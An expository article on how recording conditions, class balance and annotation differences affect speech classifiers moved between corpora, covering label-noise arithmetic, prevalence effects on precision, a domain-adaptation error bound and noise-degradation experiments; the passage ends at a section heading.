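# How differences in recording quality and annotation affect fine-tuned speech classifiers across corpora

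## Speech classifiers, speech corpora and how corpora differ

A speech classifier is a program that sorts recorded speech into categories, for example by language, by the speaker's emotion, by whether the voice is human or synthetic, or by whether a particular sound is present. In *Identifying Filled Pauses in Speech Across South and West Slavic Languages*, Ljubešić, Porupski and Rupnik (2025) trained one to find filled pauses ("um", "er" and their Slavic equivalents) on a few hours of Slovenian in which people had marked 1,314 pauses by hand. In *ParlaSpeech 3.0*, Ljubešić, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) then ran it over 6,233 hours of Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliamentary debate, where it marked 799,574 more.

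Nobody will listen to every recording that a speech classifier labels. How far to trust its labels depends on how closely the small labelled collection used to train it (the source corpus) resembles the large collection it is later applied to (the target corpus). The two can differ in how the recordings sound, how common each category is, and who decided the labels and by what rules.

### From a waveform to a label

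Most current speech classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, a large neural network trained on many thousands of hours of speech. The encoder turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors, typically one for every 20 milliseconds, each with roughly a thousand numbers in the larger models. The vectors mix information about the speech sounds, the voice and the room, so the same encoder can serve many tasks.

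Encoders differ mainly in their training task. Metzger, Srivastava and Mukhamedvaleev (2026), in *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription*, describe three that learn from unlabelled speech. The multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, trained on 60,000 hours of audio, learns to distinguish the true content of a hidden stretch of audio from decoys. HuBERT groups similar sounds into clusters and learns to predict the clusters. WavLM, trained on 94,000 hours, adds artificially overlapped speech, which helps it cope better with noise. The encoder in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, instead learned from recordings paired with transcripts, and its training favoured whatever helps to write down the words.

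To turn an encoder into a classifier, engineers add a head, a much smaller network that maps vectors to categories. For a clip-level label, the usual method is to average the vectors h₁ … h_T into one, z = (1/T) Σ hₜ, and then compute p(y|x) = softmax(Wz + b), where W and b are the head's trainable weights. *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification* (Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to identify languages. A frame-level classifier skips the averaging and applies the head to each hₜ, giving one decision per 20 ms. The filled-pause detector works this way, and a simple rule then merges neighbouring positive frames into a pause with a start and an end. Training a frame-level classifier requires labels with accurate times.

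Training can then update the whole model, including the encoder's weights (some 300 million in the common large models), or freeze the encoder and update only the head. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification*, froze the encoder to avoid retraining it for every new recording condition, and trained a head with two to four hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Whether training only the head is enough depends on the task. Derrida and colleagues tried to tell French, Spanish, German and Mandarin apart with a frozen pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder and got near-random results, though they report no figures. But with a frozen HuBERT encoder, Kaloga and Kodrasi correctly classified on average 92.5% of the clips in each emotion class for unseen speakers of EmoDB, a small corpus of acted German. Their choice of layer may partly explain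 the difference. They took the vectors from the twelfth of HuBERT's 24 layers, which had scored best in a preliminary trial. That trial also used EmoDB, so the 92.5% is probably a little high.

### Where labels come from

Expert annotation is the most expensive source of labels. A trained listener writes down each sound or pause with its start and end. Metzger and colleagues pooled eight English corpora with expert phonetic labels and got only 80 hours, or 55 after removing silence and stray speakers. ROG, the Slovenian corpus used for the filled-pause detector, holds ten hours of speech, about half of it with disfluency labels (Dobrovoljc Zor, Verdonik and colleagues, 2026, *ROG*). Even careful annotators follow different conventions. The eight English corpora use four phone alphabets between them, and some record fine phonetic detail ("narrow" transcription) while others stay close to the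 standard sounds ("broad"). Annotators also overlook pauses, which made up most of the human errors found when a phonetician reviewed cases where the annotators and the filled-pause detector disagreed.

No expert can settle which emotion a clip expresses, so corpus builders collect votes from raters. MSP-Podcast, a large corpus of English podcast clips, has at least five raters per clip. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures their disagreement as normalised entropy, which is 0 when all votes fall on one emotion and 1 when they spread evenly. It finds values above 0.6 for 20.4% of the training clips and 33.5% of the clips in one of the test sets. A single majority label hides this disagreement. A common response is to discard the contested clips, but the clips that remain are easier to classify than the audio a classifier receives in use. According to *Developing a High-performance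 Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the challenge's MSP-Podcast test data leave out every clip on which the raters reached no agreement. *Employing self-supervised learning models for cross-linguistic child speech maturity classification* (2025) explains that BabbleCorpus, a collection of children's vocalisations labelled by volunteers, kept only clips with at least 66% agreement.

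Automatic labels usually start from a transcript. A pronunciation dictionary, or a grapheme-to-phoneme (G2P) program that guesses pronunciation from spelling, turns each word into its standard sounds, but people often pronounce words differently. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spoken form differs from the dictionary form in 58.7% of word tokens in Buckeye, a corpus of conversational English from Ohio. The errors are also more common for some groups of speakers. Metzger and colleagues compared the output of one G2P program, eSpeak, with human labels, weighting each wrong sound by how many of its articulatory features were wrong. The error was 2.3% for Mandarin-speaking learners of English and 25.8% for people with aphasia after a stroke. Some of that gap comes from the annotation, since the learners' corpus has broad transcripts, which are closer to dictionary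 pronunciations.

Forced alignment uses a recording, its transcript and a pronunciation dictionary to find the most probable start and end time of each sound. In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) report that boundaries from the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), the most widely used tool, differ from hand-corrected ones by 12.1 ms on average in TIMIT, a corpus of read English, and by 13.9 ms in Buckeye. Forced alignment assumes that the transcript is right. A missing word often causes only local errors, but McAuliffe and colleagues warn that small deviations can sometimes ruin the alignment of a whole utterance. Transcripts usually omit filled pauses, and a phonetician who checked MFA's output on parliamentary speech for *ParlaSpeech 3.0* found alignment problems at filled pauses, repetitions and repairs.

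Speech recognisers also give a time for each word, and many large corpora use these times because they come with the transcript. They are much less accurate than forced alignments. In the *ParlaSpeech 3.0* check of 324 words, 85.8% of MFA's word alignments were within 30 ms of the true time, against 39.5% of the recogniser's. Chu and colleagues also find that Whisper systematically places words about 150 ms early, which shifts labels by seven or eight frames for a classifier that decides every 20 ms. The error seems to come from how the times are extracted rather than from the audio model. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports a mean error of 41.2 ms on TIMIT for a Whisper model's own word times, even with the best internal signals selected and the constant lag removed. The same model reached 10.5 ms after training on human boundaries.

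The labels that take the least effort to collect are the tags that uploaders attach. In *BirdSet*, Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) train on recordings from Xeno-Canto, a website where volunteers post bird sounds. Each file has a species tag but doesn't mark when the bird sings, and background species are tagged only occasionally. In speech, contributors to Common Voice, a crowd-sourced corpus of read sentences, fill in their own age, sex and accent. Arabic corpora often take the dialect label from a country or a language code, and *Arab Voices* (2026) points out that such labels mix differences of vocabulary and grammar with differences of pronunciation.

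### Three kinds of domain shift

A corpus is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the audio and y is its label. Domain shift is any difference between the source and target distributions, which is how *Shift Happens* (2021) defines "dataset shift". The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and each kind of shift changes a different factor.

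Recording shift (covariate shift in machine learning) changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) unchanged. Derrida and colleagues produce it deliberately by adding simulated wind to sentences from Common Voice. A French sentence is still French in the wind, but the classifier can fail on it because the classifier only approximates p(y|x), and training made that approximation good only for audio like the source data. However, wind loud enough to drown out the words also changes p(y|x), even though the labels stay the same, because the audio no longer determines the language. Added noise does not reproduce how people raise and alter their voices in noisy places.

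Class-balance shift (label shift) changes p(y) but not p(x|y), how each class sounds. The MSP-Podcast training data in the emotion challenge have 29,243 neutral clips and 1,120 fearful ones (26 to 1), while a balanced set from the same challenge has 400 of each. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y), so the correct probability for a clip depends on the class balance. If a clip sounds equally like fearful and neutral speech, the correct probability of fear is 50% in the balanced set and about 4% in the training mix. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore lists p(y|x) as changed under class-balance shift in its table of shifts.

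Annotation shift is a change in p(y|x) caused by the labelling. The term comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), which lists annotation policy and annotator experience among the causes. In speech, the clearest example comes from *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), which compared speakers' ratings of their own emotion with outside listeners' ratings of the same audio in MuSE, a corpus of spoken monologues. The two sets of ratings had a concordance correlation coefficient (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) of 0.299 for valence (how positive the feeling is) and −0.039 for activation (how energetic it is). Part of this gap arises because the comparison applied each self-rating to about ten segments. Even so, a classifier trained to match listeners' ratings has not learned to predict what speakers feel.

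### Real corpora differ in everything at once

These distinctions are less clear in practice, as in the versions of the emotion corpora that Kaloga and Kodrasi used.

| Corpus | Language | Kind of speech | Speakers | Utterances | Emotion classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | English | acted, scripted | 91 | 7,442 | 6 |
| IEMOCAP | English | acted, scripted and improvised | 10 | 5,531 | 4 |
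| MSP-Podcast | English | natural, podcasts | 102 | 12,053 | 4 |
| CaFE | French | acted, scripted | 12 | 936 | 7 |
| EMOVO | Italian | acted, scripted | 6 | 588 | 7 |
| EmoDB | German | acted, scripted | 10 | 535 | 7 |

IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast differ in their rooms, microphones, speakers, reasons for speaking, and raters. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) counts six annotators for IEMOCAP and 12,913 in the training set of MSP-Podcast. The two groups also mean different things by "angry". *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) found that they placed anger differently, relative to neutral speech, on scales of valence and arousal. If a classifier loses accuracy when moved from IEMOCAP to MSP-Podcast, the drop alone cannot show which of these differences caused it.

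Recording conditions and annotation also change together in birdsong data. BirdSet's training clips come from people pointing a directional microphone at one bird, while its test recordings, which are labelled with the time of each call, come from fixed microphones that pick up sound from all directions.

Pairs of corpora that differ in only one respect are rare and have to be purpose-built. BIIC-Podcast (Taiwanese Mandarin) was deliberately modelled on MSP-Podcast. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes both as spontaneous podcast speech labelled under the same protocol. They differ mainly in language, though also in speakers and recordings.

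### Scores, and what "reliable" means

For a detector, the basic counts are true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of detections that are real. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of real events that the detector finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). These counts depend on the evaluator's choice of what counts as a hit. The filled-pause evaluation accepts any overlap between a predicted and a marked pause. This rule is generous, but it suits the annotations because annotators often include some silence around a pause.

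A classifier can score well above chance on plain accuracy by always guessing the most common class. In the challenge's training data, which has eight emotion classes, a program that labelled every clip "neutral" would be right about 45% of the time. Unweighted average recall (UAR) averages the recall of each class, so the same program would score 12.5%, which is chance.

Studies of some tasks, such as fake-speech detection, report metrics that need no fixed threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Neither depends on how common the classes are, which makes them convenient for comparing corpora. But neither measures performance at the threshold a user has set. If every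 score rises by the same amount on the target corpus, AUC and EER don't change, but a detector that keeps its old threshold can produce many more false alarms.

Agreement coefficients measure how far annotators agree on labels beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for votes on categories. Two annotators marking filled pauses reached an alpha of 0.79 in Croatian and 0.81 in Serbian. For MSP-Podcast, *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* reports alphas of 0.27 for arousal, 0.33 for valence and 0.21 for dominance. It also reports a kappa of 0.23 for the emotion categories, compared with 0.48 in IEMOCAP. Filled-pause labels are therefore a much firmer standard for judging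 a classifier's answers than emotion labels.

A reliable classifier, then, has to be accurate on the target corpus, give trustworthy confidence scores, and make errors at similar rates across groups of speakers. Of the frames it rates at 90%, about nine in ten should be right. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of medical images, stresses that a change in class balance breaks this match between confidence and accuracy, and that the model then needs recalibrating. Uneven errors matter because users compare groups. Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026), in *Umm... With Transformers?*, used the filled-pause detector's output to estimate that men in the four parliaments produce 36.4% fewer filled pauses than women, an effect that comes entirely from Croatian and Serbian. Uneven errors could hardly create a gap that wide, because the detector had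 found at least 94% of the marked pauses in both languages on test clips balanced by gender, but they could create a gap of a few per cent.

Checking whether a classifier's errors are uneven across groups requires group labels, which are themselves imperfect. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) uses the sex, age and accent that Common Voice contributors reported for themselves, and treats these labels as working categories, not as measurements of identity or accent. Only 1,237 of its 1,500 test clips had a usable age label.

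## How label errors and changed conditions distort a measured score

A test score measures how often a classifier agrees with the test labels. Even if the classifier stays the same, its score can change because some labels are wrong or because the mix of test clips differs from that of the target corpus. Some of these effects are large, and simple arithmetic predicts their size.

### Wrong labels in the test set

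Take a classifier with two classes that is right on a share a of the clips, and a test set in which a share e of the labels is wrong. Suppose that the two kinds of error are independent, so the classifier is no more likely to fail on a mislabelled clip than on any other. Its answer matches the label in two cases. Either both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, because with only two classes two wrong answers must be the same answer. The observed accuracy is therefore

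a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With one label in ten wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, and one with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The gap between them shrinks from five points to four because the formula multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here. A perfect classifier would score 0.90, the label ceiling of this test set.

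Anyone who knows e can solve for the true accuracy, a = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e), but the corrected figure is less precise. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives how many noisy test samples are worth one perfectly labelled sample, assuming a known error rate and independence, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. As a rough estimate from the binomial variance, when a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, about four noisy clips measure accuracy as precisely as one clean clip.

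Errors in event labels are often mostly of one kind, as with the filled pauses that annotators overlooked. If annotators overlook a random share m of the real events, a detector's measured recall stays the same, but its measured precision is the true precision times 1 − m, because every overlooked event that the detector finds counts as a false alarm. With m = 0.10, a true precision of 0.95 is measured as 0.855.

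### When the labels and the classifier share errors

The first formula assumes that label errors and classifier errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. Let c be the share of clips on which the label and the classifier are both wrong. The observed accuracy is then a − e + 2c, whether or not the errors are independent. Under independence c equals (1 − a)e, but it can be as low as zero or as high as the smaller of the two error rates. With e = 0.10, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 can score anything from 0.85 to 0.95. One with a true accuracy of 0.90 can score anything from 0.80 to 1.00, and it scores 1.00 if its mistakes are exactly the mistakes in the labels.

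Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, studied this problem in spam filtering, where the best filters make fewer errors than the people who label the messages. Against labels with a 6% error rate, a filter that is truly wrong 0.5% of the time could show an error anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and a filter that is wrong 1% of the time anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could score better. If the label errors were independent of the filters' errors, only sampling noise could reverse the ranking. Reversals do occur in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) simulated removing correctly labelled images from two standard image test sets to raise the share of mislabelled ones, and concluded that where label errors are common, people who choose a model by its measured accuracy are more likely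 to choose one that isn't the best.

One speech recogniser often produces both the training labels and the test labels, so the two can share its errors. Whisper's word times run early, so a frame-level classifier trained on them will learn to answer early too. It will look accurate against test labels from Whisper, and only hand-corrected labels will reveal the shift. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a similar problem in speech synthesis for Central Kurdish. One recogniser drafted the training transcripts, which were then revised by hand, and the same recogniser scored the synthetic speech. Researchers who reuse this method for Badini or Hawrami, two other Kurdish varieties, may partly be measuring how closely those varieties resemble the Central Kurdish read speech the recogniser was trained on.

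A second labeller with a different origin gives some protection against errors shared by the training and test labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of text classification, used a single generator for both sets of labels, so it also ran a language model from a different family over all 1,065 test items. The two labellers agreed on 96.5% of the items, and the disputed labels explained only 11% of the classifier's mistakes. This check would miss errors that both labellers make, so the 3.5% disagreement is a minimum estimate of labelling error.

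### A measured ceiling: the ends of turns in Tamil phone calls

Few speech corpora come with an estimate of their label ceiling. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) provides one for a dataset of Tamil phone calls, which it uses to build a classifier that decides at each pause whether the speaker has finished, so that a voice assistant knows when to reply. An audio language model from Google labeled the data, and it agreed 97.5% of the time with a person who listened to 197 clips without seeing any labels. Label accuracy was 99.3% on clips where the two sources of evidence about the pause agreed, and 93.5% where they conflicted. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the test set gives a ceiling of 97.1%.

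The best model scored 86.13% on 4,168 clips from 30 held-out calls. If 2.9% of the test labels are wrong and the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, its true accuracy is about 88.4%. The errors are probably not independent, because the same language model also labelled the training clips and the classifier may have learned to repeat its mistakes. True accuracy would be 89.0% if the classifier repeated none of the label errors and 83.2% if it repeated all of them, so most of the measured errors are real mistakes by the classifier.

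The ceiling is uncertain because 97.5% agreement on 197 clips means five disagreements, which fits a true error rate from about 1% to 6%. The same listener judged every clip, hearing each one once. Santhoshkumar corrected three of the listener's verdicts after all seven candidate language models had given a different answer. Rechecking only the verdicts that differed from the models' answers can raise the models' score but not lower it.

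A ceiling on the measured score matters more as classifiers improve. *asr_eval* (2026), a paper on scoring speech recognisers, estimates that 1 to 2% of words have more than one acceptable written form, even in clear speech. If a recogniser has a word error rate of 3% and 1.5 points of that come from rejecting valid alternatives, half of its measured errors are spurious.

### Precision depends on how common the class is

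Even with perfect labels, a score from one corpus may not carry over to another. Suppose that a share π of the clips (the prevalence) contains the event that a detector is looking for. The detector finds a share R of these clips, its recall, and wrongly flags a share F of the others, its false-positive rate. Out of all clips, it correctly flags Rπ and wrongly flags F(1 − π), so

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

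In 1,000 clips at 20% prevalence, a detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 flags 190 of the 200 real events and 16 of the 800 other clips, for a precision of 0.92. At 2% prevalence, the same detector flags 19 of the 20 real events and about 20 of the 980 other clips, and its precision falls to 0.49. Prevalence affects detectors of synthetic speech in the same way. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives an example for images and video in which a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is correct on only 48% of the items it flags at 1% prevalence.

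Prevalence can also change which detector looks better, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for F1. In the table below, detector A is the one just described, and detector B is an invented, more conservative one.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 20% | Precision at 2% | F1 at 20% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
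| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

A scores better on a test set with 20% positive clips, and B scores better on a target corpus with 2%. Brabec and colleagues advise against the common practice of resampling the test set to match the class balance in real use, because resampling can add large errors. They recommend measuring R and F as precisely as possible, then computing precision for any prevalence of interest. The false-positive rate needs particular care. If a detector makes 10 false alarms on 500 negative clips, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. At 2% prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.64.

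Published false-positive rates also need checking, because they use two different definitions. The standard rate divides false positives by the number of negative clips, but the makers of Smart Turn, a widely used end-of-turn detector, divide by all the clips in the test set. On the Tamil test set, according to Santhoshkumar, a rate of 10.1% by Smart Turn's definition is 27.4% by the standard one. Only the standard rate belongs in the formula, because the other already depends on prevalence.

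The calculation assumes that only the class balance changes between corpora and that each class sounds the same in both. A new microphone or codec can change R and F, partly by pushing scores across the old threshold. Even without such a change, both rates are unreliable if the evaluators used the classifier's own output to choose the test clips.

### Pooling corpora with different class balances

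AUC doesn't depend on prevalence within one corpus, but it does when researchers pool corpora with different prevalences. For example, two corpora might have 100 speakers each, with 50 positive speakers in the first and 10 in the second. A program that ignores the speech, giving everyone in the first corpus one score and everyone in the second a lower one, has an AUC of 0.5 within each corpus. Across all 200 speakers its AUC is 0.74, because most of the positive speakers are in the first corpus and most of the negative ones are in the second.

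*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) reports this shortcut in five depression corpora with 590 speakers in English, Italian and Mandarin. The share of depressed speakers ranges from 11% to 52% across the corpora, so predicting depression from the corpus alone gives an AUC of 0.697. Simple classifiers on top of frozen encoders could identify the corpus with more than 97% accuracy, which means they could use the shortcut. A depression classifier using vectors from one of these encoders, WavLM-Base, had an AUC of 0.675 when the training and test data contained different speakers from the same five corpora. When the test corpus was absent from training, the AUC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing.

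The two protocols weight the training data differently, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier used the shortcut. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that it did. Polak and colleagues dropped speakers until every corpus had a prevalence of about 19%, and the gap for WavLM-Base shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Dropping about as many speakers without changing the prevalences left the gap at 0.209. The interval around 0.023 is wide, from −0.067 to 0.115, so some of the gap may remain. Some of the variation in prevalence may also be annotation shift, because the five corpora define depression by different questionnaires or by clinical diagnosis.

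### Splitting a cross-corpus drop

When a classifier scores lower on the target corpus than on its own, the target corpus may simply be harder. A target-trained reference, a model trained and tested on the target corpus itself, helps to tell the two explanations apart. Let s(A→B) be the score of a classifier trained on corpus A and tested on corpus B, with S for source and T for target. Then

s(S→S) − s(S→T) = [s(S→S) − s(T→T)] + [s(T→T) − s(S→T)].

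The first bracket is the difference in difficulty and the second is the transfer loss. Suppose an emotion classifier has a UAR of 0.80 on its source corpus and 0.55 on the target corpus. If a model trained on the target corpus reaches 0.62 there, then 0.18 of the drop is difficulty and 0.07 is transfer loss. If it reaches 0.78, difficulty accounts for 0.02 and transfer loss for 0.23, so better adaptation could raise the score much more.

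*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, explains that comparing a model's score on new data only with its source score is misleading, because the new data may be harder. For example, finding wheat heads in photographs is harder in fields where the wheat grows more densely, and even a model trained on those fields would score lower there. On data from police stops in New York, models did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on those groups or locations didn't reduce the disparities, so poor transfer didn't cause them. *WILDS* suggests that the data for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

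The split depends on a fair reference, which needs as much training data as the source classifier had, and that much is rarely available. EmoDB, for example, has less than a twentieth as many utterances as the version of MSP-Podcast in the earlier table. A reference trained on it would probably score too low, making the corpus look harder and the transfer loss look smaller, or even negative. For several of its datasets, WILDS replaces part of the source training data with target data, which keeps the total size about the same. The resulting score may still be a little low, because one model has to fit both distributions.

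Label errors distort the split too. Random errors in the target labels lower both the reference score and the transferred score. By the earlier formula, with one label in ten wrong, a transfer loss of 0.10 shows up as 0.08, and the lower reference score makes the corpus look harder than it is. A difference in labelling rules instead increases the measured transfer loss. The reference classifier learns the target corpus's rule and the transferred classifier doesn't, so disagreement between annotators counts as transfer loss even if the recordings are identical.

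Averaging transfer losses over many pairs of corpora can mislead, because the same loss can be trivial for a hard target and serious for an easy one. An error that rises from 30% to 35% has grown by a sixth, while one that rises from 5% to 10% has doubled. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), which studied reviews of 22 types of product, therefore also reported the ratio of the two errors. Very small losses may mean nothing, whether expressed as a difference or a ratio, since three training runs of the Tamil classifier with identical settings, including the random seed, differed by 0.87 points.

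### A bound on the target error

Training a target reference requires target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how much one can know about the target error with labels from the source corpus only. Their result applies to classifiers with two classes. Let H be the family of classifiers under consideration, for example every possible linear head on one frozen encoder. For every classifier h in H,

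ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of h on the source and target corpora. An in-corpus test measures the source error.

The divergence d(S, T) is computed from the audio without the labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source clips and at some rate on target clips, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs in H. If the difference is small for every pair, the corpora are similar for the classifiers in H, even if a listener could easily tell them apart.

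The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint classifier, h*, which is the classifier in H with the lowest such sum. A small λ means that h* does well on both corpora, and a large λ means that no classifier in H can.

The proof takes three steps. On the target corpus, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target corpus is at most their disagreement rate on the source corpus plus half the divergence, by the definition of the divergence. On the source corpus, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

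The bound usually gives no useful numerical guarantee for speech. Corpus-identification results for the depression data suggest that a linear head can tell two corpora apart almost perfectly. When it can, half the divergence is close to 1, and the bound permits any error rate. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term, which alone is about 5.7 for a linear head on 1,024-dimensional vectors and 10,000 unlabelled clips from each corpus. Transfer can still succeed when the divergence is large. Glorot and colleagues found that the features that transferred best between product types also made the types easier to tell apart.

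### Why aligning the audio is not enough

The bound still helps show what a remedy can and cannot fix. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains an encoder or a head to make source and target audio look alike, which reduces the divergence. It uses no target labels, so it has no information about λ. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is zero if both corpora follow the same labelling function and that function belongs to H. Corpora with different annotation rules violate the first condition.

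Santhoshkumar first labeled the Tamil clips with a rule that marked the speaker as not finished if there was a pause inside a single segment of the transcript. The listener agreed with only 44.4% of the labels in this class, because the listener judged whether the utterance was complete as a sentence, while the rule came closer to marking whether the speaker was going to continue. These differ when a person finishes one sentence and starts another. Across all 197 clips, the two sets of labels disagreed 29.9% of the time. If they are treated as two corpora with exactly the same audio, the divergence is zero and there is nothing to align, yet every classifier is wrong on each disputed clip under one set of labels or the other. So λ is at least 0.299 for this sample, which Santhoshkumar had deliberately balanced across types of pause.

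Alignment can increase λ, the best joint error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports an earlier finding that, for image classifiers, this error was much higher on features from an adversarially aligned network than on those from an ordinary pretrained one. A difference in class balance between the corpora is one possible cause. If alignment makes the two corpora indistinguishable, any classifier must label the same share of clips as positive in both. For the depression corpora with 52% and 11% positive speakers, the classifier's error rates on the two corpora would then add up to at least 0.41, however good the encoder was.

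Training on labelled target clips reduces the effect of λ. Ben-David and colleagues also considered training on a mixture that gives target errors a weight α and source errors a weight 1 − α. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). If the divergence d is 0, λ is 0.30 and α is 0.8, the difference is at most 0.06. With a high α, training relies mostly on a small number of target clips and may fit their peculiarities. The best α depends on the divergence and on how much labelled data each corpus has.

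## Experiments that degrade the recording and keep the labels fixed

Splitting a drop in score into difficulty and transfer loss requires a fair reference and labels that mean the same thing in both corpora. Experimenters can get both by creating the recording shift themselves. They take one labelled corpus, make several versions of it, such as one with added street noise, and run the same classifier on every version of the test clips. The speakers, words, class balance and labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the audio. They can also degrade the training clips in the same way, which gives them a target-trained reference with exactly as much training data as the source classifier.

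The degradation has to affect all classes alike. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026), classifiers trained on speech in which the noise differed between classes scored much higher on noisy test clips than on clean ones. Noise cannot add information about the content of speech, so these classifiers must have learned to recognise the noise.

### Four languages in babble, wind and clipping

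In September 2026, Derrida and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment of this kind on speech. They made three degraded versions of Common Voice sentences in French, Spanish, German and Mandarin: one with background conversation (babble), one with simulated wind, and one with the clipping that an overloaded microphone produces. The babble and wind ranged from a tenth to ten times the power of the speech (signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to −10 dB).

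For each run, they fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 encoder on 4,500 clips, then tested it on 4,500 others in all four versions. They tried 20 hyperparameter settings per configuration and kept the one that did best on validation clips from the training conditions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent; chance is 25%. For the three pooled rows, the training data came from the three conditions not named in the column heading.

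| Training audio | Clean | Babble | Wind | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3 | 84.8 | 73.6 | 92.1 |
| Babble | 90.3 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 85.4 |
| Wind | 93.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 91.9 |
| Clipping | 94.8 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 92.9 |
| Pooled, plain | 93.7 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 92.3 |
| Pooled, MMD | 95.1 | 81.9 | 71.7 | 94.6 |
| Pooled, DANN | 94.8 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 93.6 |

A classifier trained on clean speech loses 21.7 points of accuracy in wind. One trained on windy speech reaches 81.2% there, which recovers 7.6 of those points. The recovered points are transfer loss, and the remaining 14.1 are difficulty. In babble, the 10.5-point drop splits into 7.9 points of difficulty and 2.6 of transfer loss, and with clipping the 3.2-point drop splits into 2.4 and 0.8. Most of each drop therefore remains even after training on matching audio. Difficulty here means the loss that training on 4,500 matching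 clips did not recover, and other training data may still reduce it. One of the pooled classifiers scored 94.6% on clipped speech without training on any, compared with 92.9% for the classifier trained only on clipped speech.

The 95% bootstrap intervals are 72.3 to 74.8 for the clean-trained classifier in wind and 80.1 to 82.4 for the wind-trained one, so the transfer loss is real. The intervals are probably a little too narrow. Their width matches what 4,500 independent clips would give, but only 870 speakers recorded the clips. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which was 0.87 points for the Tamil classifier. Differences of about a point in the table therefore mean little.

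Transfer between babble and wind is very uneven. In babble, the wind-trained classifier scores 4.8 points lower than the babble-trained one. In wind, the babble-trained classifier scores 20.1 points lower than the wind-trained one, and 12.5 points lower than the one trained without noise. Derrida and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. Wind noise is mostly low-frequency, while babble covers the same range as the speaker's voice, so the two may lead a classifier to rely on different parts of the signal, but the experiment did not test this.

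A classifier's accuracy on its own training condition was a poor guide to its robustness. The wind-trained classifier had the lowest accuracy on its own condition but lost the least on the other three, an average of 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the classifier trained on clean audio, 5.7 for clipping and 10.9 for babble. *Mic-drop* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that classify places, such as parks or stations, by their sound. Two networks scored 82.5% and 83% on the recorder that supplied their training data, but on other recorders the average drop was 19% for one and 34% for the other.

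### Forcing features to match

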